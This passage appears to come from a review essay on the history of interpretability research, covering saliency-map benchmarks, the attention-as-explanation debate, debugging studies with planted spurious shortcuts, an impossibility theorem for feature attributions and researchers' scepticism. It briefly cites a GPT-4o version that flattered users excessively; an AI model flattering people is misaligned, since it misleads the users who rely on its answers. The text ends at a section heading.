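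Smoothing a finished map can improve its score on RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR), even though it adds no information about the network. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can make up for scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not for a solid missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the benchmark persistently favours blurry maps. ROAR is therefore reasonable evidence that the basic methods don't isolate the informative pixels, but weak evidence about which method is most faithful.

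### Attention weights as explanations

Many text classifiers of the time seemed to come with a built-in attribution. Such a network computes a vector hₜ for each word and then takes a weighted average:

h = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

The attention weights αₜ are never negative and sum to 1, and the network computes its prediction from h. Researchers often drew the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

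In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice of treating attention weights as explanations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They concentrated on BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's vector also depends on the words around it. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

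"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients and the change in output when the word is left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. In the BiLSTMs, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the way a BiLSTM mixes information across words. Its weight on a word such as "waste" applies to a vector that may contain information from the whole sentence.

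To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained network and kept everything else fixed. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, a confident "negative", with most of its attention on the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and produced the same score. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each data set, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01, and often found very different ones.

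Different attention weights can produce the same score. Suppose three words would contribute −4, −2 and 0 to the score if each had all the attention. The weights (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0) both give a score of −2, although they highlight completely different words.

The exceptions included hospital records that indicated diabetes, where shuffling the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were strong evidence by themselves. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that one prediction may have several plausible explanations.

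### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The average film review had 179 words and the model output a single number, so it was unsurprising that they found alternatives.

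Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTM classifiers. In the first, they gave every word equal weight and retrained the network to see whether it needed attention. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at best 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these tasks because attention can't explain much if the network doesn't need it. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

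They then trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were surprisingly stable for brief film reviews. They already varied a lot for records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

Next, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights one text at a time, but on all four remaining data sets they found networks with clearly different attention and about the same F1 score as the originals.

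The last test asked whether attention weights were useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context, and imposed fixed weights on the words. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
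| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The alternative weights were usually much worse, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than no weighting. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the original attention had learned something meaningful about which words matter.

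The two sides disagreed partly about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of why the network made its prediction, so they saw an equally good alternative as a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, but not the only one. If an explanation need only be a plausible rationale, a second one doesn't make it false. Only a study with people could show whether it is plausible, though, and neither side ran one. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that it makes sense to demand a unique explanation when the goal is faithfulness, and that their own results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true account.

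The reply therefore concedes a good deal about faithfulness. But the networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend differently don't settle whether attention is faithful, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, and each one's attention could be faithful to its own computation. Their test with the simple classifier has a weakness similar to ROAR's, since it shows that the highlighted words are useful to another model, but not that the BiLSTM relied on them. The shuffling experiment is more direct evidence. If shuffling a network's attention weights hardly changes its output, the original weights had little to do with that output.

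In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith also manipulated the attention weights of trained text classifiers and reached a conclusion between the two. Higher weights tended to matter more, but the relationship was noisy, and rankings based on gradients often predicted a weight's effect better than its size did. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova later questioned why anyone worried about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already existed. Others still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides and checks its own model by removing the sentences with the highest attention to see whether the predictions change.

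### Could people find the faulty model?

Even a faithful map is of little use if people can't act on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted known faults in image classifiers, then tested both the maps and the people who used them.

In one test, researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, but placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on them. Most of the 15 attribution methods highlighted the background. For 13 methods, the maps' structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map covering only the background was between 0.44 and 0.70.

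The exceptions, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored 0.063 and 0.075, although they had won the ROAR benchmark. But when Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, these two ranked highest. The ranking of methods therefore depended heavily on how the ideal map was defined.

The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for an image whose label was correct in one training run and wrong in another. The similarity between the maps was at least 0.73 for every method, so a person would probably not notice the difference.

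For the user study, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
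|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a network whose top layer had random weights and one that had never seen the breeds in question. But they judged these networks, and the one trained on wrongly labelled data, mainly by their mistaken predictions and rarely by the maps. When the network relied on the background, most participants said that the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the network.

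Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people failed to identify faulty models from attributions, but some of the maps may have made people more suspicious. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating for the network with the background fault was two points lower than for the sound network. The task may also have understated the maps' importance, because people who know dog breeds can see when a label is wrong. The researchers cautioned that users without such knowledge might behave differently.

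People can also manipulate feature attributions to mislead users on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite Heo and co-authors (2019) and Slack and co-authors (2020) among the evidence that such manipulation is easy.

### When nobody knows what to look for

There was already evidence that explanations can reveal a bad shortcut. For instance, Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations still help when the user does not know which shortcut the network has learned.

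The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network had learned this shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the class with the signal. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

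They then compared maps using SSIM. For hand X-rays and the hospital tag, the average similarities were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
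| Spurious against normal network, image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The second row shows that they also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it, so an engineer who saw a bright tag would have trouble telling a real fault from a false alarm. Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

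The third row represents the situation of an engineer who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues took it as evidence that the maps don't reveal the fault. The evidence is convincing for guided backpropagation, but by their own rule of thumb a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so the other maps did change. The bigger obstacle is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and the engineer has no normal network for comparison, so a change in the map would be hard to notice and harder to interpret.

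They also ran a larger user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. One group learned in advance about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on concepts that the user names, or from a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control condition showed only the predictions. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

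| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanations led people to reject the spurious network. Each lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues marked as statistically significant. SmoothGrad did this without lowering the rating of the normal network, so it was of some use, but a rating of 3 would be unlikely to keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Even with a warning, only TCAV lowered the spurious network's rating to 2.

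The word *ineffective* in the title is therefore a bit strong for the user study, but it is right for anyone who expects a clear answer from a map. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the broader claim, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious signals. It also proposed a measure for comparing explanations of different types. Evidence that an explanation contains a detectable trace of the fault would not by itself show that people notice it.

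Other studies with people also gave mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues report that in a study by Alqaraawi and co-authors (2020), LRP maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images. In a study by Nguyen and co-authors (2021), attributions helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

### What the impossibility theorem says

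When one attribution method fails an experiment, a better one might still succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that a whole class of methods can't be relied on for some questions. Been Kim co-authored this paper, the randomization tests, the ROAR benchmark and both debugging studies, so the evidence against attributions comes partly from the same people, although the kinds of test are very different.

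The theorem concerns what a model would do if one feature changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether increasing some feature would raise or lower the chance of approval. An engineer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about the model's output f for inputs near the actual input x.

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness, here with an average over baseline inputs X in place of a single baseline (φⱼ is the attribution of feature j):

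Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The setting must also allow the feature to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include many piecewise linear functions, as the class of reasonably sized ReLU networks does.

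Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about the model's behaviour near x. For example, if a model has one feature, with input x = 2 and baseline 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0), whatever the function does in between.

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Attribution | Effect of slightly raising x from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
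| f(x) = x | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| f(x) = min(3x, 4 − x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| f(x) = min(2x, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| f(x) = max(−2x, 2x − 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |

The first three models have the same attribution but each behave differently around x = 2. The last has zero attribution, although its output is quite sensitive to the feature. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't mean the feature has no effect.

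The example extends to any number of features. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, linearity treats each function separately and completeness then gives

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Whether the function fⱼ rises, falls or stays flat near xⱼ, its values further away, where at least some of the baseline lies, can give the attribution any value. This is why the theorem needs a rich class of models and a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood.

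Bilodeau and colleagues use a hypothesis test to define random guessing. Let h(φ) be the probability that a user who sees the attribution φ says "the output falls". Some models whose output rises and some whose output falls share this φ. The user is right about the first kind with probability 1 − h(φ) and about the second with probability h(φ). The worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, which is also the total for a user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin.

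Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of this mistake from a study of clinical trials. In it, Liu and co-authors concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The last row of the table shows why that doesn't follow in general.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem is a worst-case result. It requires the user's rule to work for every model in the class, including strange ones, and the rule might work better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility by reporting that these methods can also fail on average, both in a mathematical analysis of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets of tables and images. Someone could still avoid the theorem's conclusion by making strong assumptions about the data or how the model was trained,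 but would have to justify them.

In the table, the value 2 correctly measures how much the output differs from the baseline output, so the theorem doesn't show that integrated gradients or SHAP compute the wrong thing. The mistake is to read 2 as a measure of how the output responds to small changes near x. Defenders of these methods can fairly say that completeness doesn't guarantee anything about small changes, but people often use attributions as if it did.

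Most attribution methods are still reliable for linear models. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change, which is enough to distinguish all three of the models with an attribution of 2, but it is unreliable for larger changes.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs altered to test it. For the second model in the table, f(1.9) = 2.1 and f(2.1) = 1.9, so two runs are enough to suggest that raising the feature lowers the output. A real network with many features needs many more runs, but they measure its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an attribution.

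*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result and calls it bleaker, because it applies to extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper also proves that attributions can succeed on such functions if they score groups of features together instead of one at a time.

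## From failed saliency maps to doubt about interpretability, 2018–2023

The experiments and proofs described so far concern particular methods. It is harder to establish whether they turned machine learning researchers against interpretability in general. The most direct evidence is one researcher's memory of a conversation in 2018. The critical papers of the next few years show what doubters were willing to argue in print, and most did not come close to rejecting the field.

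### A remark at Google Brain

Chris Olah spent five years at Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, before he started an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In a 2024 social media post, he recalled a walk with a senior colleague shortly before he left Google. The colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah explained that saliency maps had put the colleague off. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", reprints this post and another in which Olah wrote that many of his Google Brain colleagues were deeply sceptical of things like saliency maps.

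In the two posts, Olah says that many colleagues distrusted saliency maps, but he describes only one who extended that distrust to interpretability as a whole.

Olah had already told the story in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a talk from February of that year. He said a colleague of many years had told him that all interpretability research was obviously bullshit, and he guessed that quite a few people might agree. He didn't mention saliency maps, but he was telling the story to invite sceptics in the audience to come and argue with him, so he had no particular need to explain the colleague's reasons. The link to saliency maps comes from a post he wrote about six years after the conversation, and his wording leaves it unclear whether the colleague gave this reason or Olah inferred it.

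Olah told the 2024 version while explaining why he had wanted a new name for his own work. The story suits that purpose well, so a second witness would be useful, though this is no reason to think he made it up. The colleague remains anonymous, and Saphra and Wiegreffe don't provide independent confirmation because their evidence on this point is Olah's own posts.

### What the colleague could have known

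The remark probably came before the best-known evidence against saliency maps. *Interpretability and Safety* (2018), an event notice from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, dates a seminar by Olah to 14 September 2018. A second, undated MIT CSAIL notice with the same speaker and title includes a biography that puts his five years at Google Brain in the past tense and says he will join OpenAI in October. If both notices describe the same seminar, as seems almost certain, Olah left Google around September 2018 and the conversation took place shortly before that. The full paper on the randomization tests came out in October.

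The colleague could still have known about the results. The papers on input shifts and tiny perturbations dated from 2017. Four Google Brain researchers wrote the short version of the paper on randomization tests, which was available by June 2018, when Sundararajan and Taly replied to it. That version was harsher than the October paper because Adebayo and colleagues had not yet concluded that the plain gradient passed the tests. Anyone at Google Brain who heard about the work that summer may have heard a stronger claim than the one in the October paper.

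This is only a possibility, since Olah doesn't mention any paper. A researcher who had looked at enough noisy maps might have lost patience with them without a formal test. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that scepticism about saliency methods was growing when the term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in 2020, but at least three of the seven papers they cite for this came out after Olah had left Google.

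### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, raised a different objection in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019). She objected to training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. For decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, for example, she wanted people to use models they could understand from the start.

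Her main argument was a logical one that didn't depend on the randomization tests. If an explanation agreed with the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Suppose a short set of rules imitates a credit-scoring network and gives the same answer for 90% of applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 would get an explanation for a decision the network didn't make, and they would have no way of knowing.

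Rudin also used saliency maps as an example, showing a photograph of a husky with one map for the correct label and another for "transverse flute". The two maps looked much the same. Such a map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin illustrated her preferred alternative with an example from criminal justice, where American courts had used a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. She compared COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm had learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check them by hand. They would also make it easy to spot a mistyped number of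 prior offences, which could go unnoticed in a complicated score. Rudin concluded that people often accept a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that doesn't exist.

The logical argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, such as the rules in the credit example or the local linear models that LIME fits. It is weaker against explanations that only report a fact about the model. If greying out a patch of a photograph lowers the class score by 0.3, a report of that drop is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything else the network does. An incomplete explanation misleads users who mistake it for the whole reason, and the husky example shows that this mistake is easy to make.

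Rudin's alternative also depends on finding an accurate model that people can read, which is much easier when the inputs are ages and prior offences than when they are pixels. She still had some hope for images, and her group had built a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. She wanted to require interpretability for the most serious decisions.

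### Leavitt and Morcos on intuition

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos came closer to criticising the whole field in their 2020 paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that researchers relied too much on intuition, accepting methods because the output made sense to people and seldom stating in advance what result would count against a method. In their view, this had already produced illusory progress.

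Saliency maps were one of their two case studies, and research on single neurons was the other. Some neurons in an image classifier respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and hardly at all to others. In 2018, Morcos and other co-authors had switched off neurons and measured the effect on accuracy. They found that the neurons that were easiest to interpret were no more important than the confusing ones. Researchers may assume otherwise because a neuron that responds mainly to cats is easy to describe as the one the network relies on to recognise them.

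A saliency map scores the pixels of an image, while research on single neurons concerns the network's internal units. If two such different techniques went wrong in the same way, the problem is unlikely to lie in the mathematics of gradients, and could affect methods that nobody had tested yet. This gives a sceptic a much better reason to distrust interpretability in general than the failure of saliency maps alone.

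It is a reason to distrust the research, but it is little evidence about whether networks can be understood. Leavitt and Morcos recommended turning intuitions into hypotheses that experiments could disprove. For example, someone who thinks a network uses a certain neuron to recognise cats can predict that switching off that neuron will reduce accuracy on cats more than switching off a randomly chosen one. If it doesn't, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the neuron responds to many cats.

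The colleague's remark makes most sense as a judgement of this kind, especially in the 2023 version, which was about interpretability research. Randomizing a network's weights and computing a map again required no new technology, so researchers could have done it in 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps. Yet popular methods went without this check for years, and an outsider might reasonably ask what else the field had failed to check. But some of the people who tested the maps had helped to develop them, which suggests the field could correct its mistakes.

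### The medical argument

In medicine, doubts about explanations led to advice on what doctors and regulators should ask for. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. Many people hoped explanations would help doctors trust a system when it was right and notice when it was wrong or biased. Ghassemi and her co-authors thought current methods were unlikely to do this for decisions about individual patients.

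One example was a heatmap for a network that had diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The bright region contained part of the lung, but also the edge of the heart and some blood vessels. The network might have detected a cloudy patch in the lung, as a radiologist would, or it might have responded to the shape of the heart or a texture left by the X-ray machine. The map would look the same in each case. A doctor who sees a bright area over the lung will probably assume the network found what the doctor would have looked for.

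This problem remains even if the map is perfectly faithful about location, so better saliency methods wouldn't necessarily fix it. Like Rudin's example of the husky and the flute, it concerns the limits of what a map can express, which the randomization tests don't address.

Adriel Saporta and co-authors measured a more basic ability in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, published in 2022. They compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding, including collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. Radiologists had outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. One measure of success was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area that they cover:

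IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either outline

All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but the gap between it and the radiologists was widest on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

Part of the effect of size follows from the measure, which penalizes the same excess area more when the finding is small. If a map highlights all 100 pixels of a lesion and 300 pixels outside it, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. If it highlights all 10,000 pixels of a larger finding and 300 pixels outside it, the score is 10,000/10,300, or 0.97. Saporta and co-authors also used a more forgiving measure, which counts a success whenever the map's most prominent point falls inside the true outline.

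Like the earlier localization contests, this study doesn't measure faithfulness. If a map highlights the wrong part of a lung, either the map misrepresents the network or the network used that part. The difference matters little to a doctor who wants the map to locate the disease, because the map fails either way, but an engineer looking for a fault in the network would need to know which it was.

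Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended testing a system thoroughly on data from the hospital that developed it and from elsewhere, and they warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. Their advice was narrower than the phrase "false hope" suggests, because they still saw a role for explanation methods in developing and auditing models, where researchers can look for patterns across many cases.

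### Four conclusions that people run together

These authors agreed that some popular explanations were bad, but they drew different conclusions from it. The debate becomes clearer if four claims are kept apart:

- Some explanation methods fail.
- Post-hoc explanations mislead people.
- Nobody can understand how neural networks work.
- Testing a model's performance is enough.

| | Some methods fail | Post-hoc explanations mislead | Networks can't be understood | Performance tests are enough |
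|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Yes | Only those from failing methods, for certain tasks | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Rudin | Yes | Yes, in high-stakes decisions | No | No |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Yes | Not as a general rule | No | Not claimed |
| Ghassemi and co-authors | Yes | Yes, for individual patients and with current methods | Not claimed | Largely, for approving clinical systems |

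None of them concluded that all interpretability research is worthless, but a later article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), came much closer. Hendrycks and Hiscott described five cases to show that interpretability had produced almost no returns, and listed saliency maps first among the early disappointments after feature visualization. They wrote that a 2020 paper had found that "this method" barely changed when layers of a network received random values. The 2018 randomization tests found the same for guided backpropagation, but maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed drastically. Hendrycks and Hiscott treated saliency maps as a single method and so presented a mixed result as a general failure.

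In 2018, it was a large step to conclude from the failure of some saliency methods that post-hoc explanations in general were unreliable, because other methods had passed the tests and many had not yet been tested. Later research strengthened the case. The debugging studies showed that people often missed a model's faults even when they had attributions, and a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues ruled out certain uses of integrated gradients and SHAP. But those results mostly concern feature attributions. In one of the studies, people who knew what to look for did reject a faulty network when they saw results from TCAV, which is also a post-hoc method. The claim that post-hoc explanations in general are unreliable is therefore too strong, though by 2022 there was good reason to demand evidence before relying on any particular one.

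**From misleading explanations to networks that nobody can understand.** This step fails, because an attribution can mislead even when the model is completely transparent. Consider two models with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

At the input (1, 1), the models f and g both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input a score of 1/2 in both models. At (1, 0), f outputs 0 and g outputs 1/2, because f requires both inputs and g doesn't. This difference is clear from the two formulas but not from the scores at (1, 1).

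The failure of guided backpropagation is also hardly evidence that larger networks are unintelligible. Nie and colleagues showed that the method redraws the input image even in an untrained network with one convolutional layer, which is simple enough to analyse with a short formula. The method would therefore fail whether or not larger networks are intelligible.

Hendrycks and Hiscott had a separate reason for pessimism. They doubted that anyone could compress the behaviour of a modern AI model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They quoted a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argued that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved that problem long before.

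That is a good argument against a short description of everything a network does, but a short description of one thing it does, such as relying on snow to recognise wolves, can still be true. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reply that summaries leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. This is a serious objection to using a summary as a guarantee of safety, but a summary can still help find a fault. Hendrycks and Hiscott also think networks can be understood to some extent, and they recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say they have used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

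Even if nobody could understand a neural network, performance tests wouldn't necessarily be enough to judge it. If a certain tag appeared on 95% of a hospital's X-rays showing pneumonia and 5% of its other X-rays, a network that relied only on the tag would be right about 95% of the time on new images from that hospital. At a second hospital, where half of the images carried the tag regardless of the diagnosis, it would be right only half the time.

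Testing at the second hospital would therefore expose the fault, as Ghassemi and her co-authors would expect, unless that hospital tags its X-rays in the same way. Tests can only catch faults that affect the cases they include, and explanations might help people decide which cases to add. The debugging studies suggest that attributions can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag but often raise false alarms.

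People can rely on performance tests without believing that networks are unintelligible. LeCun's reported position in the 2017 debate didn't depend on saliency maps, although the maps' failures may have made it easier to defend.

### Other sources of doubt

Some of the general scepticism about interpretability dates from before 2017, which counts against saliency maps as its main cause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. He has a stake in describing recent work as a breakthrough, but Lipton had also raised doubts about the field's definitions and aims in 2016.

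One would also expect sceptics to mention saliency maps. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, lists objections he often meets. Some people think that the best models will necessarily be the hardest to interpret, or that explanations of complex systems will become too complex to use. Others regard AI as engineering, in which results matter more than understanding. Some object that interpretability is only analysis and hasn't improved models or made AI safer. Some also appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the researcher Rich Sutton's claim that simple systems with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge.

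None of these objections depends on saliency maps. Potts discusses only one attribution method, and he counts it as a success because Zeiler and Fergus used it to find a better ImageNet classifier in 2013. But his list reflects one researcher's experience, and he compiled it seven years after the conversation Olah recalls. By then, anyone put off by saliency maps in 2018 might have had newer reasons for the same opinion.

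The complaint about usefulness seems a particularly plausible rival explanation. Potts, an interpretability enthusiast, conceded that he had no success story in AI safety. His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its internal workings. A busy engineer who saw many such cases might ignore interpretability even if saliency maps worked perfectly.

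Methods for interpreting language models were also failing tests at about this time. The dispute over attention weights began in 2019. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report trouble with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations to find out what information those activations contain. In badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Yet the field was growing quickly. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, first took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics conference. In 2020 the association's main conference added an interpretability track.

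Failed methods therefore didn't stop people from entering the field, at least in language research. But growth there doesn't show that outsiders took the work seriously, and language models were attracting more attention anyway. Opinion may also have been worse in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant method. Vision had more influence on the rest of machine learning at the time, so a loss of confidence among vision researchers could have spread well beyond them. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main vision conference as to any of the language association's conferences.

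No published survey conducted in these years appears to have covered whether machine learning researchers distrusted interpretability and why. No citation study appears to sort the papers citing the randomization tests by whether they reject particular methods, post-hoc explanation or the whole field. Olah's account makes it credible that saliency maps turned some researchers against interpretability, but nobody has measured how many.

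## How circuits researchers set their work apart, 2018–2023

In the 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah says he introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his research from saliency maps, so that sceptics like his colleague at Google Brain would reconsider it. At OpenAI he used the term for his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. The team also needed evidence of a kind that saliency maps had lacked. Its most thorough attempt to provide this concerned ten neurons that respond to curves.

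### From better saliency maps to circuits

In March 2018, Olah was still trying to improve attribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018) described two weaknesses in saliency maps. First, they score individual pixels, which may be the wrong unit because a pixel means little without its neighbours and changes with brightness or contrast. Second, each map covers only one class at a time and ignores the hidden layers between input and output.

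They proposed scoring the hidden layers instead. A user could then ask whether a detector for floppy ears had contributed to the label "labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of one pixel had. If aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i, its score was

aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ

The method is input×gradient with an activation in place of a pixel. The researchers also altered the backward pass through the max-pooling layers, because the true gradient gave noisy, chequered pictures. Guided backpropagation had altered the backward pass for a similar reason, so the method was not yet fully separate from saliency maps.

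In its closing discussion of trust, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable. It also raised the concern that attribution itself might be flawed, because inputs interact. For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ seems to deserve all the credit. Reversing the order shifts the credit to x₁.

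They thought this problem disappeared between adjacent layers. Before its ReLU, a unit computes

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

Each input unit adds wᵢaᵢ, whatever order the inputs change in. Zero is still the reference value, but here it has a natural meaning, since a ReLU unit at zero is inactive. The argument is sound for a single step, and it suggests studying a long calculation one layer at a time. For layers further apart, circuits researchers had only their experience that attributions from high-level features to the output were more consistent than attributions to pixels.

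### Three claims and a standard of evidence

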